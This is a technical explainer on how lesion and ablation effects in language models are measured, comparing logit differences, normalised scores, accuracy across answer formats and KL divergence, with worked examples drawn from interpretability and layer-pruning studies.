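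The table shows how often each metric ranked the worse circuit above the better one when Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by automated searches. They tested the pretrained models on four tasks from earlier circuit research. The constructed models are smaller networks with known circuits, tested on ten tasks.

| Metric | Pretrained models, signals from other prompts | Pretrained models, zeros | Constructed models, signals from other prompts |
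|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 16.4% | 38.2% | 21.7% |
| Probability difference | 17.6% | 39.9% | 7.4% |
| KL divergence | 18.0% | 41.2% | 8.7% |

In the pretrained models, the kind of lesion mattered far more than the metric. In the constructed models, the logit difference was clearly the worst of the three metrics, perhaps because it has no upper limit, so a few items with very large margins can give a circuit a high average.

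Many of these errors are small. In pretrained models, when the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuits that the logit difference wrongly ranked higher were worse by an average of only 1.25 percentage points. The average was 4.6 points when the replacements were zeros, which is more worrying. Some disagreement is inevitable, because Geng and colleagues judged the circuits by whether answers matched, which reintroduces the threshold.

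Their results are also a reason to put less trust in agreement between metrics. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons in pretrained models (8.5%), all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher, and in 144 of these, that circuit was worse by at least 5 points. The metrics are all computed from the same logits after the same lesion, so they share any error that the lesion introduces.

Other experiments are less sensitive to the metric. When *Weight Patching* (2026) searched for the parts of a model that control how it follows instructions, it found nearly the same heads and neurons with KL divergence as with a measure based on the model's internal activations. Findings about which parts have the largest effects on one task may be more robust than findings about the relative sizes of those effects.

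### Where to put zero

Logit differences have no natural maximum, so researchers often normalise them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this as standard practice. For a lesioned model, the usual formula is

(LD_lesioned − LD_corrupted) / (LD_intact − LD_corrupted),

where LD is the logit difference. The intact run scores 1, and a run on a corrupted prompt scores 0. Some papers reverse the scale. In *A Implies B* (2024), which studies logic problems in models of up to 27 billion parameters, values closer to 1 mean that a part has a stronger effect.

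The formula resembles above-chance retention, with the corrupted run in place of chance. But chance on a balanced test depends only on the number of options, whereas the corrupted run depends on the prompt the researcher chose. Suppose a lesion reduces the logit difference from 4 to 2. If the corrupted prompt makes the other answer correct, the corrupted run's logit difference might be −4, and the lesioned model scores 6/8 = 0.75. If the researcher corrupts the prompt with noise and the corrupted run's logit difference is still 1, the score is 1/3 = 0.33. If a score of zero instead means no preference between the answers, the score is 2/4 = 0.50.

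The choice of zero point can change which of two tasks the lesion appears to harm more. Suppose the same lesion reduces the logit difference on a second task from 3 to 1.6, and the corrupted run on that task has a difference of −1. If zero means no preference, the second task retains 0.53 and the first 0.50, so the first is harmed slightly more. If zero is set at each task's corrupted run, the second task retains only 0.65 and the first 0.75.

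When the corrupted run prefers the other answer, a model that has lost all preference between the answers still scores above zero. If the intact difference is 4 and the corrupted difference is −4, for example, that model scores 0.5. Setting zero at the corrupted run's difference makes sense when researchers want to trace what distinguishes two particular prompts. For comparing losses across tasks, it is better to set zero at no preference, which means the same thing whichever corrupted prompt is used. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, scales its effects this way, so an effect of 1 means that the change removed the preference completely.

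Normalised scores can also fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that a score above 100% means a larger logit difference than in the full model, and that a negative score means a preference for the corrupted answer. A score of zero therefore means no preference. Scores outside the range are legitimate results, but a small denominator can also produce them.

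Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, found extreme values when they applied the formula to single MMLU questions. They normalised the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. On one question, the intact model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and a circuit 0.10, which gives a normalised score of 2.15. On another, the three values were 0.96, 0.53 and −0.13, which gives −1.57. The corrupted run can do well on such questions because the model favours certain answer positions.

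Wu and Barez propose a score that stays between 0 and 1:

1 − min(|LD_intact − LD_lesioned| / |LD_intact − LD_corrupted|, 1),

where any other performance metric can take the place of the logit difference. This removes the extreme values but also some of the information. Both questions get a score of 0, although the circuit did better than the intact model on one and preferred wrong answers on the other. Random changes in either direction also lower the score, so averaging over many items won't cancel them. A better remedy for lesion studies is to average the logit differences over all items before dividing, which makes a tiny denominator much less likely.

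Another solution is to leave out the difficult items. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) keeps only examples in which the original and the corrupted run have clear and opposite preferences. This makes the ratio stable, but the results apply only to items with wide margins, which probably withstand damage better than the rest.

### Which wrong answer should the comparison use?

In the name task, there is one obvious wrong answer. Most benchmarks have several, and researchers choose between them in different ways.

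*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) calculates the answer margin by subtracting the strongest wrong candidate's score from the correct answer's score. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same for an image classifier, and also reports the correct logit, the probability and the share of predictions that changed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the average logit of the nine alternatives from the logit of the model's original answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct option with the average of all four options, including the correct one.

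In the example at the start of this section, one lesion raised B's logit by 1. This lowered the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer by 1 and its lead over the average wrong answer by 0.33, but didn't change its lead over C. Two studies using different measures could therefore report very different effects for the same lesion.

Including the correct answer in the average makes the scale of the lead depend on the number of options. With k options, the correct answer's lead over the average of all options is (k − 1)/k times its lead over the average wrong option. That factor is 0.50 for two options and 0.75 for four, so the same lead over the average wrong option would look 50% larger on the four-option task.

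A model gets an item right when the correct answer's logit exceeds that of the strongest wrong answer, but a lesion can change which wrong answer is strongest. If A is correct and B was the strongest wrong answer before the lesion, a researcher who keeps comparing A with B can miss the damage when the lesion makes C the model's answer. Choosing the strongest wrong answer again after the lesion avoids this, but the average margin at chance then depends on the number of options. If a lesioned model's logits are independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the correct answer's average margin over the strongest wrong answer is 0 with two options, −0.85 with four and −1.49 with ten. Its average lead over the mean of the wrong answers' logits is 0 in all three cases.

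The correct answer's lead over the average wrong answer has the more convenient zero point for comparing tasks with different numbers of options. But it is less closely related to accuracy, because the correct answer can be far ahead of the average and still score below one wrong answer. Open-ended tasks may have thousands of possible wrong tokens, and answers of several tokens need a rule for combining the tokens' scores.

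### When a lesion rescales every logit

The argument that contributions add up depends on the rescaling factor, s, staying the same, but a lesion can change s by changing the size of the residual stream. Suppose a part supplies 36% of the squared length of the stream, at right angles to everything else, and contributes nothing to any logit. Removing it multiplies s by 0.8, so every logit difference grows by 25%. If added noise instead makes the stream 25% longer, every logit difference shrinks by 20%, apart from the random changes caused by the noise itself.

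A lesion that shrinks all logits by 20% would lower every positive margin without changing any answer. It would also look selective, even though it did nothing specific to any task. A task with an average margin of 4 nats would lose 0.8 nats, while a task with an average margin of 1 nat would lose only 0.2.

Real models contain neurons that work mainly by rescaling. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) lesioned three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over tokens, fell by more than 3%, while the average log-probability of the correct next token changed by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without the rescaling step, the same lesion changed neither. The lesion made the original model more confident, so it would have enlarged most logit differences.

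Researchers can separate out the effect of rescaling by holding the scale at its value in the intact model while they run the lesioned one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small, after lesioning heads that other heads are known to compensate for. With the scale fixed, the measured growth in the compensating heads fell to 81% of its original value, so about a fifth of the apparent compensation depended on rescaling.

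A simpler check is to plot each item's logit difference after the lesion against its value before. If the lesion shrinks every difference by the same factor, the points fall on a line through the origin with a slope below 1. If it subtracts a constant, they fall on a line parallel to the diagonal, and if it adds independent noise, they scatter around the diagonal. The plot uses data the researcher already has and needs no assumption about how the logit differences are distributed.

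### Comparing tasks with different margins

Raising the logit difference by 1 multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by e on every task, but the typical margin and its spread differ from task to task. Suppose task A has an average margin of 4 nats with a standard deviation of 4, and task B has an average margin of 1 nat with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the margins are normally distributed, accuracy is 84% on A and 98% on B. The table compares a lesion that lowers every margin by 0.5 nats with one that shrinks every margin by 20%.

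| Measure of loss | A, constant loss | B, constant loss | A, shrinking | B, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss in nats | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Divided by the intact average | 12.5% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Divided by the intact spread | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fall in average/spread | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of accuracy in points | 3.2 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 |

The raw loss is appropriate for measuring how much a part contributes to the answer. If a head adds 0.5 nats in favour of the correct answer on both tasks, the raw loss is correctly the same on both. Dividing by the baseline would make the head look more important on B because the other parts contribute less there. The raw loss is misleading if the lesion rescales the logits, so researchers should check for this first.

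Dividing each task's drop in average margin by its intact average margin gives both tasks the same loss when a lesion shrinks all margins by the same proportion. Like any such ratio, the result is unstable or meaningless when the intact average is close to zero, as on tasks that the model gets wrong half the time.

Dividing the loss by the spread between items relates it to accuracy, because it shows how far the lesion moved the margins compared with how much they vary. If we use the intact spread for both conditions, shrinking every margin by the same factor still looks like damage. Dividing each condition's average margin by its own spread removes this effect.

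This ratio is the μ/σ that the normal-margin model derives from accuracy, but here we calculate it directly from the margins, so we can still estimate it when the intact model answers every item correctly. For example, an average margin of 6 nats with a standard deviation of 2 gives a ratio of 3. With 300 items and normal margins, the standard error of that ratio is about 0.14. From a perfect score on the same items, we could only conclude that the ratio is probably above 2.33.

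Image-classification research divides the margin by a different spread, the standard deviation of a single item's logits. *MixedNUTS* (2024) compares the logits 0.9, 1 and 1.1 with the logits −2, 1 and 1.1. The margin between the top two logits is 0.1 in both cases, but dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.22 for the first item and 0.07 for the second. This also cancels uniform shrinking, but it makes an item on which the model barely distinguishes the options appear to have a wide margin. After a severe lesion, all the logits may be nearly equal, and the method would then magnify differences that are mostly noise.

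The average margin divided by its spread between items is the best of these measures for comparing how close a lesion brought different tasks to failure, but it still depends on which items the benchmark contains. A researcher could halve the spread without changing the average by removing the easiest and hardest items from a task. The same lesion in the same model, if it lowers every item's margin by 0.5 nats, would then lower the ratio by twice as much as before.

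## Can multiple choice be compared with open-ended generation?

An answer margin describes a single choice among a few options. In open-ended generation, the model makes such a choice at every token, from its whole vocabulary. Subtracting chance gives the two formats the same zero point, but the same lesion can still remove very different shares of their scores.

### Every token has to be right

Suppose that only one wording of an answer counts as correct, and that the model gets each token right with probability p if all the earlier ones were right. It then gets a k-token answer right with probability p^k. The table shows a lesion that lowers p from 0.99 to 0.95.

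| Answer length | Intact accuracy | Lesioned accuracy | Loss in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 99.0% | 95.0% | 4.0 | 0.96 |
| 5 tokens | 95.1% | 77.4% | 17.7 | 0.81 |
| 20 tokens | 81.8% | 35.8% | 45.9 | 0.44 |
| 100 tokens | 36.6% | 0.6% | 36.0 | 0.02 |

Chance is close to zero in every row, so correcting for it has almost no effect. The damage per token is also the same throughout, but retention falls from 0.96 to 0.02 as answers get longer. The absolute loss is largest at 20 tokens because baseline accuracy on the 100-token task is already low.

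Retention here is (p′/p)^k, where p′ is the lesioned model's probability per token, so the logarithm of retention is proportional to the answer's length, k. This has the same form as Wang and Bagci's decay curve, with length in place of fragility. If real answers followed the formula, dividing the logarithm of retention by k would give −0.041 for all four tasks.

Real answers are less regular than the formula assumes. Many tasks accept several wordings, and a model that writes out its reasoning can sometimes correct an early mistake. Errors also cluster in difficult items. If half the items have a per-token accuracy of 100% and the other half 90%, the average is 95%, but the model gets 56% of 20-token answers right, not the 36% that the formula gives for 95%. The formula is therefore better for explaining why long answers are fragile than for correcting their scores.

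Likelihood scoring counts an item as correct as long as the lesioned model still ranks the correct option first among the few listed, even if the model would never have written an option letter.

### Why pruned models can still choose

The gap between the formats is large in practice. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table gives some of their scores, with above-chance retention in brackets (calculated here assuming uniform guessing). WinoGrande has two options and the other two multiple-choice tests have four. NQ-Open asks for short factual answers.

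| Task | Format | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choice | 62.1% | 62.0% (1.00) | 59.1% (0.92) |
| OpenBookQA | Choice | 47.0% | 46.8% (0.99) | 41.2% (0.74) |
| WinoGrande | Choice | 78.8% | 80.0% (1.04) | 71.1% (0.73) |
| GSM8K | Written | 48.4% | 36.2% (0.75) | 0.0% (0.00) |
| NQ-Open | Written | 27.9% | 20.9% (0.75) | 2.0% (0.07) |

Chance can't explain the gap, because the retention scores already correct for it. Compounding errors are a plausible explanation for GSM8K, where solutions are long, but less so for NQ-Open, where answers need only a few tokens.

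He and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the softmax function. They removed single layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the directions of three vectors before and after: the residual stream, the logits and the probabilities. Except at the first and last layers, the stream and the logits kept nearly the same direction, while the probabilities often changed a lot. For small changes, they derive

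1 − similarity ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²),

where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the old and new probabilities, Δz is the change in each logit and T is the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. The variance gives most weight to the most probable tokens. The direction of the logits depends on how large the change is relative to the logits themselves, but the probabilities respond to its absolute size. If the two leading logits are 20 and 19 and a lesion swaps them, the cosine similarity of the two pairs is 0.999 for the logits and 0.65 for the probabilities.

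One weakness of this part of the account is that softmax never changes the ranking of the tokens, so it cannot turn a right token into a wrong one if the model always writes its most probable token. The swap in the example would also change a multiple-choice answer if both tokens were options, however similar the logits looked.

On multiple-choice prompts, the option letters mostly lay in the tail of the model's token distribution, where pruning shifted probabilities much less than at the top, and the same letter often remained the most probable option. The pruned model could therefore keep its multiple-choice score even when its most probable tokens changed completely.

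The other finding is that errors carry over as a model generates text. He et al. compared the intact Qwen model with a version that lacked eight attention layers as each answered a word problem. Their outputs were similar at the first token, when both had read the same prompt, but diverged sharply once each was continuing its own text. The model still solved the problem with four attention layers removed, but with eight removed it wrote a few sensible words followed by strings of digits and symbols.

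Pruning studies also tend to overstate the gap between multiple-choice and generative tasks a little, because they don't correct the scores for chance. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Llama-3.1-8B lost a quarter of its layers and then received some retraining. It kept nearly 90% of its intact accuracy on classification benchmarks, but only 63.4% on generative ones. On a four-option task with an intact accuracy of 60%, a model that keeps 90% of its raw accuracy keeps only 83% of its above-chance accuracy. Correcting for chance would close about a quarter of the gap in that case.

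### One benchmark scored in three ways

MMLU and GSM8K differ in subject as well as format. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, by Song and colleagues, scores the same MMLU questions in three ways. The first method compares the likelihoods of the listed options, the second uses the probability of each answer as a continuation of the prompt, and the third lets the model generate text until it reaches a final answer. The paper removes layers one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and plots the drop in performance against the position of the missing layer.

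With both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when one of the first few layers was removed, and most other layers seemed dispensable. With generation, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops. A researcher would therefore conclude that MMLU depends on early layers if they used only likelihood scoring, but on the whole network if they used only generation.

This result could mean that later layers do work that only generation needs, such as keeping a long answer coherent or putting a conclusion into words. It could also mean that generation is more sensitive to damage of any kind, so that removing a middle layer does the same small harm in both formats but the harm shows only in generation. Song and colleagues draw both conclusions, though only the first is about where in the network the work is done. They write that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency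 need the entire depth of the network, and that likelihood scoring underestimates how fragile compressed models are.

The readings predict different relationships between the two formats across layers. Suppose retention under likelihood scoring is 0.80 after removing an early layer and 0.98 after removing a late one. If generation is simply ten times as fragile, its retention should be 0.80^10 = 0.11 without the early layer and 0.98^10 = 0.82 without the late one. A generation retention of 0.20 without the late layer would be far below 0.82 and would suggest that the late layer does something specific to generation.

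This test needs precise likelihood scores, since a retention of 0.98 may be a loss of less than one point. MMLU is large enough to give that precision. If 5% of its 14,042 test questions change between right and wrong, the standard error of the paired difference is about 0.2 points. Researchers could also remove several middle layers at once, until likelihood scores fall too. If fragility is the whole explanation, the groups of layers that matter most for generation should then also matter most for likelihood scoring.

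Some existing results are hard to explain by fragility alone. In experiments by He and colleagues, removing eight MLP layers cut the average generation score from 22.3 to 0.8, while removing eight attention layers cut it only to 13.2. Attention layers mattered more on document retrieval, which compares hidden vectors and doesn't require the model to write anything. The average there fell from 58.9 to 53.4 without the attention layers and to 56.8 without the MLP layers. If the tasks differed only in fragility, the same type of layer would matter more on both. This evidence is weaker than a comparison within one model, because the retrieval scores come from E5-Mistral, a version trained for retrieval.

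Generation tasks also differ in how much damage they suffer. Removing a single layer harms summaries far less than mathematics or code, perhaps because a good summary can be worded in many ways, whereas one wrong number ruins a calculation. Shrestha and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* and found that the layers whose removal made accuracy on mathematics and code collapse differed between model families.

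They then tested whether the models had lost the ability to do arithmetic or only the ability to write out solutions. The models answered 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, and the researchers compared the scores of the ten digits as the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama sharply lowered both accuracy and the log-probability of the correct digit, so errors compounding over long answers cannot be the only cause of the drop on GSM8K. The written solutions often remained fluent. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364 and carried the error into the weekly total.

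Even this test doesn't fully separate location from fragility, because sums might have narrower margins than other single-token tasks. Many kinds of damage would then harm them first.

### How much can a task lose?

Song and colleagues also compared two multiple-choice tests in Llama-3.1-8B, both with likelihood scoring. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.3 (30 points), and removing later layers hardly changed it. On MathQA, a set of five-option mathematics problems, the largest drop was only 0.06, but removing middle layers also lowered accuracy. They conclude that commonsense depends on early layers and mathematics on a wider range.

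Chance is 25% on HellaSwag and 20% on MathQA. Unless the lesioned model falls below chance, a 30-point drop is possible only if the intact model scores at least 55% on HellaSwag or 50% on MathQA.

What the drops mean therefore depends on the intact accuracies:

| Task and largest drop | Intact accuracy | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 30 points | 60% | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag, 30 points | 80% | 0.45 |
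| MathQA, 6 points | 26% | 0.00 |
| MathQA, 6 points | 40% | 0.70 |

A loss of 6 points could mean mild damage or complete loss of the ability, depending on how far the baseline is above the floor. The floor can also distort the curve of accuracy drops across layers. If the early-layer drop on MathQA stops at the floor, smaller drops in the middle layers will look large by comparison, and sensitivity will seem to be spread over more of the network than it is.

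Accuracy has more room to fall on GSM8K than on MathQA. When Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and had it write out solutions to GSM8K problems, accuracy fell by up to 60 points, ten times the largest drop on MathQA. Both tests cover mathematics, so the subject alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

In Qwen3-8B, removing a single attention head in the final layer could lower GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. Such heads have been interpreted as reasoning heads. But the final layer's output goes only to the logits, so it can influence later steps of a solution only through the token the model writes. The head might be essential for writing the next token correctly without doing any of the reasoning. Likelihood scores on the same problems would help to determine whether this is the case.

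### Do metrics create sudden changes?

Compounding is central to an older dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produces the suddenness. If the probability of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99, accuracy on 20-token answers rises from 1% to 12% to 82%. When they replaced exact-match accuracy with more linear or continuous metrics, most of the curves became smooth.

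The argument also applies in reverse to lesions. A steady decline in per-token accuracy can look like a sudden drop when researchers plot exact-match accuracy against lesion dose, so a sudden drop is not evidence that the lesion switched off an all-or-none mechanism.

But a smoother metric isn't necessarily better. One of the replacements was token edit distance, which counts how many tokens of an answer would have to change to make it correct. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that if a model adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724, its answer is only one digit away from the correct 9724 but wrong by 7,000. Partial credit for digits may reward something other than the ability to add.

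Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that tipping points can remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared the models' scores with their training loss, the average negative log-probability of the next token. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. The probability of the correct option had the same tipping point.

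The Brier score improved earlier, but only to its chance level of 0.75. A model that always puts all its probability on "A" has a Brier score of 1.5 on a balanced test, so it can improve to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. A lesion could also worsen the Brier score of a model that was already guessing by making it more confident.

These results limit what the metric can explain, but they don't refute the argument about compounding. Du and colleagues tried the continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark, which are both four-option multiple choice. They did not try them on GSM8K, where solutions are long and compounding matters most.

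Format did not determine when abilities appeared, either. GSM8K and MMLU had nearly the same threshold, despite their different formats. RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a similar prompt to MMLU's, improved smoothly from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that RACE is easier because the passage contains the answer.

A third position is that individual models do change abruptly, but at different points. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to add numbers and tested them on longer additions than any in training. At some model sizes, runs that differed only in random seed split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

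To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, they gave the model the correct answer token by token and recorded its highest loss on any token. This measure is continuous but, like exact match, depends on the worst token. The scores still formed two groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a related finding, that several continuous measures jump at the same time during training.

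The second experiment by Zhao and colleagues resembles a lesion study. They replaced the last attention layer and the output matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values, then retrained the model on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some runs scored near 0% on the test because they had not relearned to answer in the required format. Others scored 25% or more, having at least learned to guess. The runs also formed two groups when measured by average loss on the answers.

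If random lesions fall into two groups with very different effects, their average accuracy is misleading. Five lesions that leave accuracy at 60% and five that reduce it to 0% have a mean of 30%, which is far from every individual result. Averaging can also make a dose curve look smooth when accuracy drops suddenly in each run. Researchers should therefore plot the individual runs before averaging them.

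### Testing the same items in both formats

The most direct way to separate the effect of format from the effect of subject is to ask every question in both formats. Suppose a lesion leaves a retention of 0.40 on written mathematics problems and 0.92 on multiple-choice history questions. The gap could come from selective damage to mathematics or from the difference in format. If retention is 0.90 on the same mathematics problems as multiple choice and 0.45 on the same history questions with written answers, most of the gap came from the format. Within each format, mathematics lost only slightly more than history.

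Some multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is not a mammal?", have no answer once the options are removed. Adding options to an open-ended question gives information away, since a model can rule out a result of the wrong size without doing the calculation. The wrong options should therefore be results of plausible mistakes. Written answers should also be about equally long in both tasks, or compounding errors will bring back the difference that the design was meant to remove.

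### Scoring a given answer

Researchers can also avoid free generation by feeding the model the question and a correct answer, then recording the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. An early mistake can't affect later predictions, because the model always continues from correct text.

The sum of the log-probabilities is the log-probability of writing the whole answer, so it still grows with length. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that effect, so the loss in the first table of this section is 0.041 nats per token in every row. But an average can hide a large loss on a single token. Suppose an intact model gives every token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.99. One lesion lowers all 20 to 0.79, and another lowers a single token to 0.01. The average loss is about 0.23 nats in both cases, but a model that always writes its most probable token would still get the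 whole answer right after the first lesion and would always fail after the second. The highest loss on any token, which Zhao and colleagues use, distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth reporting alongside the average.

The supplied text should include wrong answers too. Du and colleagues point out that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options can rise together during training, and a lesion could lower both. Comparing the probability of a correct solution with that of a copy containing one wrong number shows whether the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct one.

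This method has a serious limitation for reasoning tasks because a supplied solution contains the intermediate results, and a model that can no longer work them out may still predict the remaining tokens well. Scoring only the final answer after a complete solution would make such a lesion look harmless. It is better to examine the tokens where a new result first appears, such as the "192" after "32 × 6 =". It also helps to use solutions that the intact model wrote, because a lesioned model may give a human-written solution a low probability simply for its style.

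### Counting malformed answers separately

In open-ended generation, researchers can sort answers into correct, valid but wrong, and malformed. Suppose two lesions both reduce accuracy from 80% to 40%. After the first, half the answers are malformed and 80% of the valid ones are correct. After the second, every answer is valid but only 40% are correct. The first lesion may have damaged only the model's ability to write answers in a valid form, whereas the second changed which answers it gave.

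Code makes this easy, because running it shows where it fails. Shrestha and colleagues counted unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other invalid syntax after removing single layers. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses. Removing certain layers from Mistral produced malformed markers around the code, which can make a scoring program reject a solution before running it. A more tolerant program would still run and test these solutions.

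Strange text doesn't always lower the score. Without layer 24, Mistral kept producing rambling text after it had given a valid answer, and repetition rose steeply while task accuracy held up. A scoring program that takes the last number in the text instead of the first complete answer could have made this look like a loss of mathematical ability.

Accuracy among valid answers can hide a loss, because a lesioned model may answer in the required format mainly on easy questions. It should therefore be compared with the intact model's accuracy on the same questions. For example, an intact model might score 80% overall but 95% on the questions that the lesioned model answered validly. If the lesioned model scores 80% on those questions, its accuracy on them has fallen by 15 percentage points, but a comparison with the intact model's overall score would show no drop.

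## What does KL divergence from the intact model measure?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the lesioned model's next-token probabilities differ from the intact model's. It doesn't require a known correct answer, unlike accuracy, answer margins and the log-probability of a given answer, because the intact model is the reference.

### Definition and two examples

Let P be the intact model's probabilities for the next token at some position in a text, and Q the lesioned model's probabilities at the same position. Then

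KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. A token adds to the total if the lesion made it less probable and subtracts from it if the lesion made it more probable, and tokens that were probable in the intact model count for more. The total is in nats. It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and a lesion changes their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The KL divergence is

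0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851.

The first token is still the most probable, so a model that always writes its most probable token would write the same one as before.

Now suppose a lesion changes the probabilities from (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30). The first two terms are 0.0206 and −0.0194 and the third is zero, so the KL divergence is only about 0.001. This is 75 times smaller than in the first example, yet the most probable token has changed. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, but it doesn't show whether the most probable answer changes.

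Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence at each position in a text and then average the values. Averaging the probabilities first would give a different result, because opposite changes at different positions would cancel.

### Which direction?

Swapping P and Q changes the result. In the first example, KL(Q‖P) is 0.092 instead of 0.085. The difference can be much larger when one model gives a token almost no probability and the other doesn't. The table shows two such cases, in which a second token has all the remaining probability.

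| Effect of the lesion on one token | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to one in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| Rises from one in a million to 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 |

KL(P‖Q), the usual choice in lesion studies, rises sharply when a lesion removes tokens the intact model might have written, but only slightly when the lesion adds tokens the intact model would almost never write. A model with the second kind of damage might write nonsense at one step in ten when sampling at random, yet its KL(P‖Q) would be only a tenth of that for the first kind. The reverse direction, KL(Q‖P), is therefore also worth reporting when a lesioned model produces gibberish.

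*IHDec* (2026), which removes parts of the prompt instead of parts of the model, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL divergence. It is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q. *IHDec* criticizes KL divergence for making one of the two distributions the reference and for becoming infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P allows. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

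The first objection matters less for lesions, since the intact model is a natural reference. The second matters mainly when rounding produces a zero, because in theory softmax never does. The two measures also have different scales, so researchers can't compare values from a study that uses one with values from a study that uses the other. In the first example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.022, about a quarter of the KL divergence.

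### How KL divergence grows with the change in logits

For small changes, there is a simple relationship between KL divergence and the logits. Let Δᵢ be the amount that a lesion adds to the logit of token i. The softmax function then gives

ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = ln E[e^Δ] − Δᵢ,

where E is the average over tokens, weighted by P. Taking this average on both sides gives an exact formula:

KL(P‖Q) = ln E[e^Δ] − E[Δ].

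If the changes are small, ln E[e^Δ] is approximately E[Δ] + ½ Var(Δ). The two averages cancel, which leaves

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Var(Δ),

where the variance is also weighted by P. The approximation gives 0.076 in the first example, where the exact value is 0.085, and is almost exact in the second.

A lesion that adds the same amount to every logit has a KL divergence of zero because it doesn't change any probability. A lesion that shrinks every logit by the same factor usually has a positive KL divergence, even though it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. For example, if the logits are 4, 2, 1 and 1, halving them gives a KL divergence of 0.15.

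The variance also grows with the square of the change, so a lesion that moves every logit twice as far has about four times the KL divergence, as long as both changes are small. If two attention heads add the same small amounts to the logits, removing both causes about four times the KL divergence of removing one. KL divergences therefore don't add up the way contributions to a logit difference do. Taking the square root of twice the KL divergence returns it to the scale of the logits. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats corresponds to logit changes with a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats.

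Because of the same square law, a common shortcut doesn't work for KL divergence. Researchers often estimate the effects of many lesions from gradients, which show how fast a measure changes at the intact model, instead of running the model once for each lesion. KL divergence is at its minimum at the intact model, so its gradient is zero and the estimate is zero for every lesion. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) therefore measures KL divergence by carrying out each lesion.

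*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the variance itself, without the factor of ½, to find the heads in GPT-2 small that compensate for lesions of other heads (backup heads). It ranks each head by how much the variance caused by removing it grows once the main heads are also removed. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. This figure was still 90.5% when the squared logit changes were weighted equally across tokens, so most of the success came from comparing each head's effect with and without the main heads.

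The variance approximates KL divergence less reliably when a lesion is large. Suppose the intact model gives one token a probability of 99% and a lesion lowers that token's logit by 10. Half the variance is 0.5, but the exact KL divergence is 5.3. *Conditional Co-Ablation* acknowledges that the approximation may not hold for a full lesion, and treats the variance as a measure of the change in its own right.

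### Why lesion studies use it

KL divergence is task-agnostic in the sense that researchers can calculate it without labels, a chance level or a rule for marking answers. They can use any text, including text with no correct continuation and tasks the intact model fails, where accuracy cannot fall further.

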